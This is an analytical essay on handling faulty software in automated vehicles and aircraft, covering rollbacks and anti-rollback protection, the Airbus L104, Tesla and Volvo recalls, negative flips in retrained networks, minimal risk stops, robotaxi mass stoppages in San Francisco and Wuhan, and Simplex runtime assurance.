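An analyst needs about 50 crashes before the update and 25 after it to have an 80% chance of telling a halved crash rate from an unchanged one, at the usual 5% significance level. Waymo had 13 construction-zone incidents in spring and 11 closed-lane incidents in autumn. If the cars had driven equally far on motorways in both periods, those figures would be consistent with anything from a 60% fall in the rate to a rise of nearly 90%. The incidents prove that the hazard remained after the June remedy, but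 there are too few to show whether the remedy helped.

A before-and-after comparison also reflects other changes, such as the season, the cities served or the drivers' habits. While an update spreads through a fleet, the cars still without it can serve as a comparison group, which would avoid this problem because both groups are on the road in the same weeks. Tesla had such a group in early 2024, but it was small. At the earlier crash rate, the 209,000 cars without the Autopilot remedy at the end of March would have had fewer than two relevant crashes a month. People may also use cars that go months without an update differently from the rest. A maker could get a better comparison by choosing at random which cars get the update first and recording the miles each group drives. That means knowingly leaving some cars unrepaired for longer, which is easier to defend when the maker would have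 staged the release anyway.

In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for the distance driven on Autopilot in each week after the recall, with separate figures for cars with and without the remedy. Those figures are needed for part of this comparison.

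## Is the earlier version safer?

A great advantage of restoring the previous version over writing a repair is that the maker does not have to understand the fault first. It needs only good evidence that the fault began with an update. Restoring the software from before the August 2025 update might have been a quicker way to deal with Waymo's school-bus defect than writing a fix, although the cars would have lost the update's other improvements.

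A car that rolls back automatically after a failed installation returns to software it was running minutes earlier. An ordered rollback is harder, because the new version installed correctly and may have run for weeks before anyone noticed the danger. By then the car may have no copy of the old version, or may have changed in ways the old version cannot handle.

### What has to fit

A control unit with two partitions keeps the previous version only until the next update overwrites it. If someone finds a fault three releases later, the car has to download the older image again. The maker must still have that image and valid signed records for it. Under Uptane, the Director's records may expire after a day, so the maker would have to sign new ones.

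The old version also has to work with the car's current hardware and data. Suppose a carmaker changed its camera supplier in March, and software from before March cannot read the new camera's signal. Cars built since then cannot run the older software, and neither can an older car that got the new camera after a collision. Similar problems arise if the map format has changed, or if the new version converted saved settings, such as the camera's calibration, to a form that the old one cannot read. If an update changed several control units, the carmaker usually has to roll them all back at the same time.

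Learned software adds a dependency that is harder to see. Engineers may tune planning software to the output of one particular perception network. If the maker rolls back only the perception network, its messages to the planner still have the right format, but the typical errors in them change. For example, the older network may slightly overestimate the speed of cyclists, an error the newer planner was not tuned for. A check of message formats would miss this, so it is safer to restore a perception network and a planner that have already been used together on the road.

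Even when everything fits, going back helps only if the old version's own faults are less dangerous than the new one's.

### When security measures block the old version

Makers also deliberately prevent cars from returning to earlier software. Suppose version 7 of a control unit's software has a security hole and version 8 closes it. Once version 8 is installed, anti-rollback protection, such as Uptane's release counter, makes the unit reject version 7, so an attacker cannot reinstall it and exploit the hole. Some processors blow microscopic fuses to record the highest release number they have accepted. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so even the maker cannot get the chip to accept version 7 again.

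Suppose version 8 makes the car brake hard for shadows. The car may then need version 7 back the same day for safety, even though it should refuse version 7 for security reasons.

If a car rejects lower version numbers, the maker usually releases the old code under a new, higher number. To replace version 8, for example, the maker labels the version 7 code as version 9, signs it and sends it out as an ordinary update. The car accepts it because 9 is higher than 8. An attacker cannot do the same without the maker's keys.

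Relabelling alone would reopen the security hole, though. The maker can add version 8's security repair to version 7's driving software, but nobody has driven with that combination, so it needs testing, which slows the rollback. The maker can reduce this problem by giving the neural networks and their settings one version number and the operating system and wireless software another, so that it can roll back the first without changing the second. Some makers may prefer to raise the counter only when a release closes a serious hole. Cars can then switch freely among the versions released since the last increase, but an attacker can also install any of those versions.

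The unit must also wait until the new version has passed its self-test before raising its counter. If it raises the counter earlier and the update fails, the new version does not work and the counter blocks the old one from running.

### The Airbus reversal

In late November 2025, Airbus ordered one of the largest software rollbacks on record. The software was conventional flight-control software, not AI, but the case shows how long a rollback takes when an older version without the fault is available.

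On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet (about 10,700 m) in smooth air when its nose pitched down by itself. The plane lost about 100 feet (30 m) of height, according to *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reproduces a preliminary report by US accident investigators. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries.

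Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computers, two units that move control surfaces on the tail and wings. Airbus said in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines dated 28 November, that solar flares could disturb one model of the computer when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move in a way that overloaded the aircraft's structure. Earlier software versions on the same model did not have this weakness. Airbus told airlines to return to version L103+ before the next flight, and US and European regulators made this compulsory the same day.

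Radiation acts on hardware, but software can help protect against its effects. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single particle can flip a bit in any computer, and that designers plan for it. Several channels can do the same calculation and outvote a faulty one, or the software can keep three copies of critical data. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough of either protection. That is a guess, and investigators had still not published a final report when New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) appeared in August. If the guess is right, rolling back worked because it removed the vulnerable function.

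About 3,000 A320-family jets were in the air when Airbus issued its alert about the faulty software, according to CTV News. They could all land normally because the order applied before the next flight. A grounded airliner endangers nobody, and airlines have trained staff at many of the airports where their jets land. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued by the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, also let airlines make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The regulators thus accepted a little more flying with the faulty software so that it could be withdrawn in an orderly way.

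Airbus allowed three hours of work per aircraft. A mechanic loads the old version onto one computer, checks its part number, then repeats this on the other. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US version of the order, estimates labour at $255 per aircraft. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change.

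The diagnosis took much longer, and the alert came 29 days after the incident. Investigators had to consider turbulence, the pilots and the sensors before they suspected the computer. A maker can roll back an update without understanding the fault, but it first has to suspect the update, and it has little reason to do so after a single event on one aircraft out of thousands.

Some of the computers cannot take new software, and some aircraft have no means of loading it, so mechanics had to replace the computers. Industry sources first estimated that more than 1,000 aircraft might need new hardware but later lowered the figure, according to Aaj News' *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025). On the other aircraft, mechanics had to load the old version by cable from a device they carried into the cockpit, and at least one major airline did not have enough of these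 devices.

Aaj News also reported that Airbus did not know in real time which version each aircraft was running. Its alert gave no serial numbers, so airlines spent much of the first day working out which jets were affected. A carmaker that uses Uptane would already have had most of that information, because its cars report their software when they connect. But airlines use the cable to protect against cyberattacks, and people who want to limit remote power could reasonably argue that a few days of delays are worth accepting for a fleet that nobody can reprogram from a distance.

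The older version had drawbacks too. AeroMorning called it a paradox that Airbus had designed L104 as an improvement, and Airbus' alert links L104 to a package named "Safety beyond Standard". Airlines that returned to L103+ lost whatever L104 contributed to that package. Airbus also had to suspend rules in its parts catalogue about which units could replace which. EASA then banned airlines from putting L104 back on the affected aircraft, the opposite of anti-rollback protection. In July 2026, it confirmed that they could install later computers instead of staying with L103+.

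### Tesla's version 10.3

Tesla found a fault much faster in October 2021, partly because many drivers noticed it at once. Late on Saturday 23 October, the company released version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, an early-access driver assistance system, to a limited group of owners. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* quotes online descriptions of the update as "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

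NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives Tesla's explanation of why new software could make its cars warn or brake for a collision that was not coming. Two chips in the car share the computing, and one sleeps in some parked modes, such as Sentry Mode. With the new software, the chips could lose communication when the car woke up. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and could calculate a negative speed for other vehicles, which triggered the false warnings or braking.

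So an AI function failed even though there may have been nothing wrong with what its networks had learned. The networks might have made no errors in a test on stored images. To find the fault, engineers would have had to let the car go into sleep mode, wake it and drive off in traffic.

Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. In the other cars, it had disabled the collision warning and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to "the nearest available version", or done both. By Sunday evening engineers could reproduce the fault and had written a fix, which they tested overnight. Tesla began sending it out on Monday morning and switched the disabled functions back on in cars that installed it. When the company filed the recall on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the fix or a later version. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

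The filing does not give the number of cars that went back from version 10.3 or the version they received, so it does not confirm the complete reversal implied by NHTSA's statement that Tesla "uninstalled" 10.3 (Claims Journal, 2021). The older software was a stopgap for about a day, and the remedy was a newer version.

Switching off emergency braking for one day was a defensible alternative to restoring the older version. False braking can cause a rear-end collision, and the drivers were supposed to be watching the road anyway. But with the feature off, they had no automatic braking in a real emergency. If the correction had taken several weeks, as the final remedy for the Jeep hybrids did, restoring a working older version would have been much better.

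That older version, like every release of the beta since October 2020, included a function that let cars roll slowly through some stop-sign junctions without stopping. Tesla decided to disable it only in January 2022, after meetings with the regulator, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V037*. Version 10.3 had the function too, so going back to an earlier beta did not introduce this fault. But an older version with a good record may still have faults that nobody has acted on yet.

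### Volvo's brake software

In 2025 a Volvo update meant to fix one safety defect introduced a worse one. Volvo had recalled 413,151 US cars because the rear-view camera could fail (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-282*, 2025). According to NHTSA, the wireless update for that recall caused a brake defect in some hybrid and electric models. If a driver coasted downhill for about 100 seconds in a mode that slows the car with its electric motor and then pressed the brake pedal, the car might not brake at all.

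Volvo traced the fault to version 3.5.14 of the brake control software, released on 25 April, in its first filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). According to its amended filing, the company received the first report on 13 May, reproduced the fault on 11 June, warned owners the next day, and launched a recall with new software on 16 June. Volvo knew of three accidents, none with injuries, and counted 11,469 affected US cars.

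Restoring the previous software might have brought the camera fault back, but it would still have been safer on a hilly road, since a driver can turn round and look if the rear camera fails but has few ways to stop if the brakes do. Once Volvo had reproduced the brake fault, a rollback could have reached owners at most five days sooner than the new software. In the meantime, the company told owners not to drive their cars and to turn off the mode that triggered the fault. The filings describe the remedy only as "new software", which could even be older brake code under a new version number.

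A maker also cannot plan a rollback by model year alone. A dealer notice from Volvo Cars covers certain 2020 to 2024 models, but only cars that had received a replacement brake module. The fault therefore seems to have depended on the combination of software and hardware, so two cars that look identical could need different treatment.

The camera remedy did not last either. In December 2025 Volvo filed a new camera recall for the same cars because, it told Reuters, it had found another cause of the same symptom (Claims Journal, 2026). Cars that had already received the first remedy needed the new one too, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2025).

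### Better on average, worse on some cases

Engineers could describe and remove the faults in the Tesla, Airbus and Volvo cases. A retrained neural network can become more dangerous in some situations without any such fault. It may make fewer mistakes overall and still fail on cases that the old model handled. Researchers call each of these failures a negative flip. A positive flip is a case that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right.

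Suppose a maker tests two versions of a perception network on 10,000 recorded scenes.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 350 | 150 |

The old version makes 500 mistakes and the new one 300, so the new one looks clearly better. But it fails on 150 scenes that the old one handled. The negative flip rate over $N$ test cases is

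$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong}}{N} = \frac{150}{10{,}000} = 1.5\%.$$

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides by the number of cases the old model got right, which here gives 150 out of 9,500, or about 1.6%.

Rolling back would fix the mistakes on the 150 scenes but bring back the mistakes on the 350. If all the scenes are equally common on the road, this reduces total harm only if a mistake on one of the 150 does more than 2.3 times as much harm, on average, as a mistake on one of the 350. That is quite possible, since the 350 might be parked cars that the old version placed a little too far to the left, while 40 of the 150 might be school buses with their lights flashing. An overall accuracy score would not show this difference in harm.

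Waymo's school-bus defect fits this pattern, since it came from an update that presumably improved the software's predictions in general. Koopman's situation-by-situation standard in effect requires almost no negative flips in the situations that matter most.

An update can introduce many new errors, called negative flips, even when it lowers the overall error rate. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that learn new categories in an update. In one test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. But on 6.14% of the photographs in those categories, the old model was right and the new one was wrong. The two error rates imply that the new model corrected another 9.37%, so it made about two new mistakes for every three it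 fixed.

Ricci and colleagues also propose a way to reduce such flips. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest. The margin is the gap between the right category's score and the highest score among the wrong ones. Adding categories shrinks the margins, so a small change can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. During training, their method adds a bonus to the new categories' scores, so the model has to learn wider margins for the old categories to offset it. The bonus is removed when the model is in use. The new model is also trained to copy the old model's correct answers, a technique called distillation.

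In a separate ImageNet test, one version of the method cut the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09%. It also lowered the error rate on the old categories and hardly changed the error rate over all categories. The reduction is useful, but two-thirds of the flips remained, so a carmaker could not release a network on the basis of this result. The test also used single photographs, whereas a car's cameras capture many images a second. A wrong answer in one image may do no harm, but a network that consistently misclassifies a certain kind of lorry will get it wrong in every image.

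Engineers can set a stricter target. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that treats the flip rate as a limit on the new model, possibly zero. For training, the researchers relaxed this limit into an additional goal, so training doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within it on the road. A maker can still enforce a limit of zero in testing before release by rejecting any network that fails a serious scene its predecessor passed. If the new network passes 300 varied school-bus scenes without an error, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of such scenes. At a rate just below 1%, a fleet that passes thousands of buses a day could still make many errors daily.

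A more flexible approach is to keep both versions and choose between them case by case. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that an updated language model was about to fail on a question the old one had got right, so that the system could hand the question back to the old model. They compared signs such as the new model's confidence and how much the versions disagreed, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and code. Combining several of these measures rarely beat the best single one.

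The experiments did not involve cars. A car using this method would have to run both networks at once and compare them within the fraction of a second it has to react. The maker would also have to keep the old network compatible with every new camera and map, and retest the pair at each update.

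## Is a stopped vehicle a safe vehicle?

Restoring older software can keep a car driving, but a driverless car has to stop if no version is fit to drive, or if the car has lost a sensor, its power supply or its link to the operator. The case for withdrawing a faulty function from a whole fleet therefore depends on every car finding somewhere to stop without endangering people.

### How a car brings itself to a stop

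A minimal risk manoeuvre begins when the car detects that it cannot go on. *Automated vehicles* lists almost 30 possible reasons, from broken sensors and gaps in mobile coverage to flash ice, roadworks and passengers who interfere with the controls. A failed sensor is easy to detect because it stops sending data, but software that misjudges a scene is much harder to catch because every self-check still passes. When Waymo's software failed to recognise a motorway construction zone, for example, nothing triggered a manoeuvre.

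The car then chooses where to stop. The better places demand more from a car that has just lost some of its abilities.

| Stopping place | What must still work | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own lane | Brakes, enough steering and forward sensing to follow the lane, and power for several seconds | Traffic behind may hit the car or be unable to pass |
| Hard shoulder | All of that, plus sensing to the side and rear for lane changes, and a way to tell where the shoulder is | Fast traffic passes close by, and passengers may step out into it |
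| Motorway exit, side street or car park | Nearly the whole driving system, possibly for minutes | The fault may get worse on the way |

A serious fault tends to leave the car stopped in an unsafe place. A car that can no longer detect traffic behind it may be unable to cross two lanes to the shoulder, so it stops where it is. Engineers can give it more options by adding a second power supply and a backup set of sensors.

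### UN Regulation 157

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) puts figures on the manoeuvre for automated lane keeping systems. These drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. A driver has to stay in the seat, ready to take over. The regulation sets out this sequence:

1. When the system finds that it cannot continue, it asks the driver to take over. It keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down, but normally may not stop.
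2. The request becomes more insistent within four seconds.
3. If the driver does not respond, the system starts the manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may start at once.
4. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder after a severe failure.
5. It stops wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. The regulation's examples include the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane.
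6. The system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car must not move again without manual input.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The system may therefore have to drive for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after it detects a reason to stop.

The regulation requires a lane change to a safer place only from systems capable of one, so it allows some cars to stop in a live motorway lane. A system that does change lanes must aim not to make a vehicle behind it brake harder than 3.7 m/s². Even if its sensors detect nobody in the next lane, it must assume that a car is approaching from just beyond their range at 30 km/h over the limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. A car that has slowed to 60 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit therefore needs sensors that reach about 125 metres behind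 it to move into the next lane. Braking before looking for a gap makes the lane change harder, because a slower car needs a longer clear distance behind it. About 15 metres is enough for the last move onto the hard shoulder, where the assumed traffic is slower.

The planned UN rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN official said should take effect in January 2027 (AFP, via CTV News), are less specific. According to the proposed guidance, they set out when a car must stop, but not how or where (GlobalAutoRegs). In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that the text did not require a report when a car successfully stops in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs). If that gap remains, a company could leave a car across a fire station's exit without having to report it as a failed manoeuvre.

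### What follows the stop

After a car stops, somebody has to decide what to do with it. A driver in the seat can usually drive it away. For a car with no driver, *Automated vehicles* describes a remote operator who can leave it where it is, send it back into traffic or have it move slowly to a better place. On a motorway, the operator has a strong reason to move a car that is blocking a lane. But the connection may drop halfway, or the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car may also be surprised when it moves. And the operator sees the scene mainly through the car's own sensors, which may be what failed.

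National rules differ on how much a remote operator may do. In Germany, the operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and can suggest others. In Switzerland, if the system cannot move off by itself, only a driver at the scene may move the car.

*Automated vehicles* cites earlier work that judges a stopping strategy by how often cars stop, how risky the position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. A simple way to combine them is

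$$R = f \times h \times T,$$

where $f$ is the number of stops per hour of driving, $h$ is the risk per minute of standing in that position, and $T$ is the number of minutes until the car moves or someone removes it. If $h$ is the same in both cases, a car that blocks a lane for two hours creates 60 times as much risk as one that blocks it for two minutes. Regulation 157 says a lot about braking and lane changes but sets no limit on $T$.

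The paper also proposes that a car should not drive in places where its emergency stop would leave an unacceptable risk. That would solve the problem at the design stage, but it would make the car much less useful. For example, a car that drives perfectly well on an elevated road without a hard shoulder might be barred from it because it would have nowhere good to stop.

### Tandon and colleagues' evidence

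Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping is not the same as being safe, based on 11 publicly reported incidents from 2022 to 2026. They found these in news stories, a California hearing, a court case and material from San Francisco's transport agency. For each incident, they judged whether the weakness lay in the machine's perception, planning or control, and suggested an improvement.

Two cases from Austin fit the argument well. In 2026, a car stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. The car blocked an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away by hand. In 2024, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as their designers intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

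The collection cannot show how often this happens. It contains only failures and omits the many stops that caused no trouble, and five of its 11 entries come from the same hearing. One entry concerns a food delivery robot. Some of the others involve cars that failed to stop when they should have, such as one that drove away from police during a traffic stop. Those incidents support the paper's call for cars that understand people better, but they do not suggest that stopping is dangerous.

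Guidance from remote staff is one of the remedies Tandon and colleagues favour. It may help greatly when a single car cannot handle a situation, but in the mass stoppages the weak point appears to have been the remote staff or the link to them.

### Cruise's stoppages and the 2023 crash

In 2022, Cruise's cars stopped in San Francisco streets after losing contact with the company's servers. Wired reported that nearly 60 of them stopped over about 90 minutes on the night of 28 June. In 2023, about 10 robotaxis stopped at the same moment in North Beach. Tandon and colleagues describe them clustered in the travel lanes of a neighbourhood with narrow streets, unable to clear the road, and recommend that a failing car pull over to a safe area before it stops.

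Pulling over after a crash can cause further harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The car therefore tried to leave the travel lane and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) underneath it. The company recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind.

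A rule to clear the lane would have helped in North Beach, but after this crash the car needed to stay where it was. To tell the two situations apart, the software has to detect whether the car has hit someone and where that person is now, and most of the car's sensors can't see a person underneath it. A human driver who had just hit somebody would probably have got out to look.

### The San Francisco power cut

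On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests came in a burst. A backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. The company gave no figures for how many cars waited or for how long.

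The software could evidently handle most of the junctions. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Such an arrangement can fail suddenly, as an illustrative example shows.

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 40 remote staff, and each request takes one minute. Normally a car asks for help once every 100 minutes of driving. That makes about eight requests a minute, so eight of the 40 staff are busy and nobody waits. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask every 10 minutes. If all the cars were driving, they would send 80 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 40. Cars pile up in the queue until only 400 are still driving, because 400 cars asking every 10 minutes produce exactly 40 requests a minute. The other 400 stand still, 40 of them with a member of staff and 360 waiting. More generally,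 with $c$ staff who take $s$ minutes per request, and $t$ minutes of driving between requests, an overloaded system leaves only

$$\frac{c\,t}{s}$$

cars driving, however many the company owns.

| Driving time between requests | Cars standing still, out of 800 |
|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 8 |
| 20 minutes | about 45 |
| 15 minutes | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 600 |

Between the 20-minute and 15-minute cases, a modest rise in requests more than quadruples the number of stopped cars. A company could have passed that threshold without noticing, because everything works on ordinary days. The queue also builds quickly, with about 250 cars stopped within 10 minutes of the power cut in the 10-minute case. A real queue could be worse, because a car stuck at a junction blocks other robotaxis, which may then need help too.

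Doubling the staff to 80 would reduce the number of stopped cars from 400 to about 75, but most of the extra people would have nothing to do on a normal day. Waymo instead chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. With fewer human checks, more crossings depend on the software alone. This change is good if the staff nearly always confirmed the car's plan, but Waymo did not publish how often the staff overruled the cars.

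### Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, cited media reports of at least 100 cars. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days later, put the number at 80 to 100, on main roads such as the second and third ring roads.

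One passenger told Wang that his car had stopped on an elevated section of the third ring road. His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer, and after half an hour he received an automated message citing a "network issue". He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Another passenger's emergency calls kept cutting off, and he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)). When a third passenger pressed the emergency button, staff answered within seconds, and the passenger got out and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

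More than eight months later, no root cause appears to be public. Police suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The iFeng commentary states as fact that a lost connection triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy, but gives no source. City transport officials promised on 2 April to publish their findings. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

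The ring road passenger's car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system had responded, so it was still able to drive. If Zhu is right, the cars could still detect their surroundings, steer and brake, and they blocked the road only because their designers had chosen to stop them when the link failed. One reason to stop a car that is out of contact is that nobody can supervise or help it. But a car with working sensors can drive to the roadside first and wait there. According to the same commentary, China's draft national standard on automated driving, completed in June 2026, would require cars to cope on their own when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

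Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service on 1 April. In early August, people could again book rides in three districts, although FintecDaily reported that users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. On 27 November, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that local authorities were still describing road tests to prepare for a phased return of the commercial service. The August reopening was therefore partial at best, and a stoppage of a few hours had disrupted the service for nearly eight months.

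### Floods in November 2026

The most recent stoppage came on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) that several Waymo cars could not get through the water and caused traffic jams. One blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused the service at about 11 am.

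Waymo was better prepared than it had been for the power cut, because a storm gives hours of warning. Taking cars off the road early reduces the number that can get stuck, whatever the software does in deep water. It does not help a car that is already surrounded by water. Stopping was probably right for that car, given that Waymo had recalled its fleet in May because a car had kept driving into a flood.

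### One stopped car and a hundred

Cities cope with frequent car breakdowns because they are scattered. In Wuhan, about 100 cars stopped together because they shared a point of failure, probably their link to the servers. Faulty software shared by many cars can have the same effect. A safety estimate based on how often individual cars stop does not account for such events.

Recovery also takes longer when many cars stop at once. In another illustrative example, a company has 10 crews, and each needs 15 minutes to reach and move a car. A single stopped car blocks the road for 15 minutes. If 100 cars stop together, the crews need 10 rounds, so the last cars block the road for two and a half hours, and the average is about 83 minutes. The 100 cars therefore cause 550 times as many minutes of blockage as the single car. In practice the crews would be slower, because they have to drive through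 the traffic jams the stopped cars have created.

The same jams delay ambulances and fire engines. A crew can usually drive round a single obstruction, but when many streets are blocked at once, the detour may be blocked too, and the people who would direct traffic are busy with the robotaxis. San Francisco's police were already directing traffic at junctions where the lights were out when Waymo's cars began to queue there.

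### NHTSA's demand on emergency scenes

NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about this problem on 8 July 2026. It said it had documented several cases over the previous months of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency told developers to concentrate on fixing this immediately and to present their solutions at meetings before the end of the month. It specified no penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

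In its letter, NHTSA called the behaviour a "functional insufficiency", the engineering term for a design that is inadequate for the situation even though nothing has broken down. A company therefore could not excuse blocking an ambulance by showing that its car had performed a minimal risk manoeuvre correctly. NHTSA also rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

*NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that first responders had told regulators that driverless fleets, Waymo's in particular, were "backsliding". This is an impression rather than a measurement. The fleets had grown, so crews would have met more robotaxis even if each car behaved as well as before. For a crew trying to reach a patient, though, the total number of blockages matters more than the rate per car.

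A car has to move if it is blocking an ambulance, but it has to stay stopped when a police officer raises a hand. In November, Waymo recalled its cars because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals. An update that only made the cars quicker to clear the road could make that fault worse.

### How well the defence of stopping holds up

Supporters of stopping can point out that nobody is known to have died in the mass stoppages. A stationary car cannot run anyone over. Engineers can also test a controlled stop far more thoroughly than a manoeuvre that a damaged system has to plan on the spot. A car that always stops is also predictable.

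The absence of deaths is encouraging but weak evidence that stopping is safe. Cruise's stoppages in June 2022 and in North Beach and the one in Wuhan involved about 170 cars in total. If one stop in 100 led to a death, there would be an 18% chance of seeing none in 170 stops. The cars in each stoppage also shared the same evening and traffic, so they are weaker evidence than 170 independent stops would be. The collisions in Wuhan show how a death could have happened. A count of deaths at the stopped cars would also probably miss a patient who died because an ambulance arrived late.

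An engineer knows that the car will stop when it loses its connection, but the driver behind it doesn't. On a ring road at night, that driver has a few seconds to notice that the car ahead is stationary. Hazard lights help, but it would be safer for the car to stop on a hard shoulder.

The better defence is that stopping is often the least bad option left. A car whose cameras have failed at 50 km/h should brake in its lane, because it could hit someone if it kept going. This argument does not extend to a car that has lost only its data link, or to one waiting for permission to cross a junction it can see clearly. Such a car can keep driving for the half-minute it may need to get out of the way. Stopping in the lane is justified when a car can no longer drive safely, but most of the cars in San Francisco, and probably in Wuhan, still could.

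A maker that deliberately withdraws a function can choose when to do it. If it orders a whole fleet to stop immediately, the cars can block roads, as they did in Wuhan. If it first stops accepting new trips, lets the cars finish their current ones and calls them back in groups, recovery crews won't have to deal with a hundred cars at once. However, the faulty software keeps driving for perhaps another hour. For a defect like Waymo's near school buses, the maker could remove most of the danger during that hour by keeping the cars away from school routes. If the defect could make any car accelerate into a crowd, avoiding certain routes wouldn't work, and stopping the fleet immediately might be better even if a hundred cars blocked the road.

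## Can a function be narrowed instead of switched off?

A restriction removes part of a function without leaving a hundred cars standing in the road. For example, robotaxis could avoid school routes and still carry passengers everywhere else. A restriction works only if the car can still drive well enough under it and if a person or software can tell where the danger begins.

### Spare hardware

A driverless car may have a second brake actuator, steering motor and computer, and a separate power supply, so it can still steer and stop if one of them fails. The spares add cost, weight and power consumption, and engineers have to test every switch to a spare in a moving car.

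Spares help most when they fail independently. Suppose two computers each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. If 2% of failures have a cause that affects both, such as a leak in a shared cooling system, the chance rises to about 1 in 500,000, or 200 times as high.

Copying a neural network gives even less protection, because two computers running the same network will misjudge the same lorry in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that duplicate computing remains vulnerable to such shared faults. Engineers can reduce the problem by using different algorithms or types of sensor for the same job.

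### A simple controller behind a learned one

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally drives. A safe controller can do much less, often only stop the machine, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor watches the machine and switches to the safe controller when the machine is about to cross a limit. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

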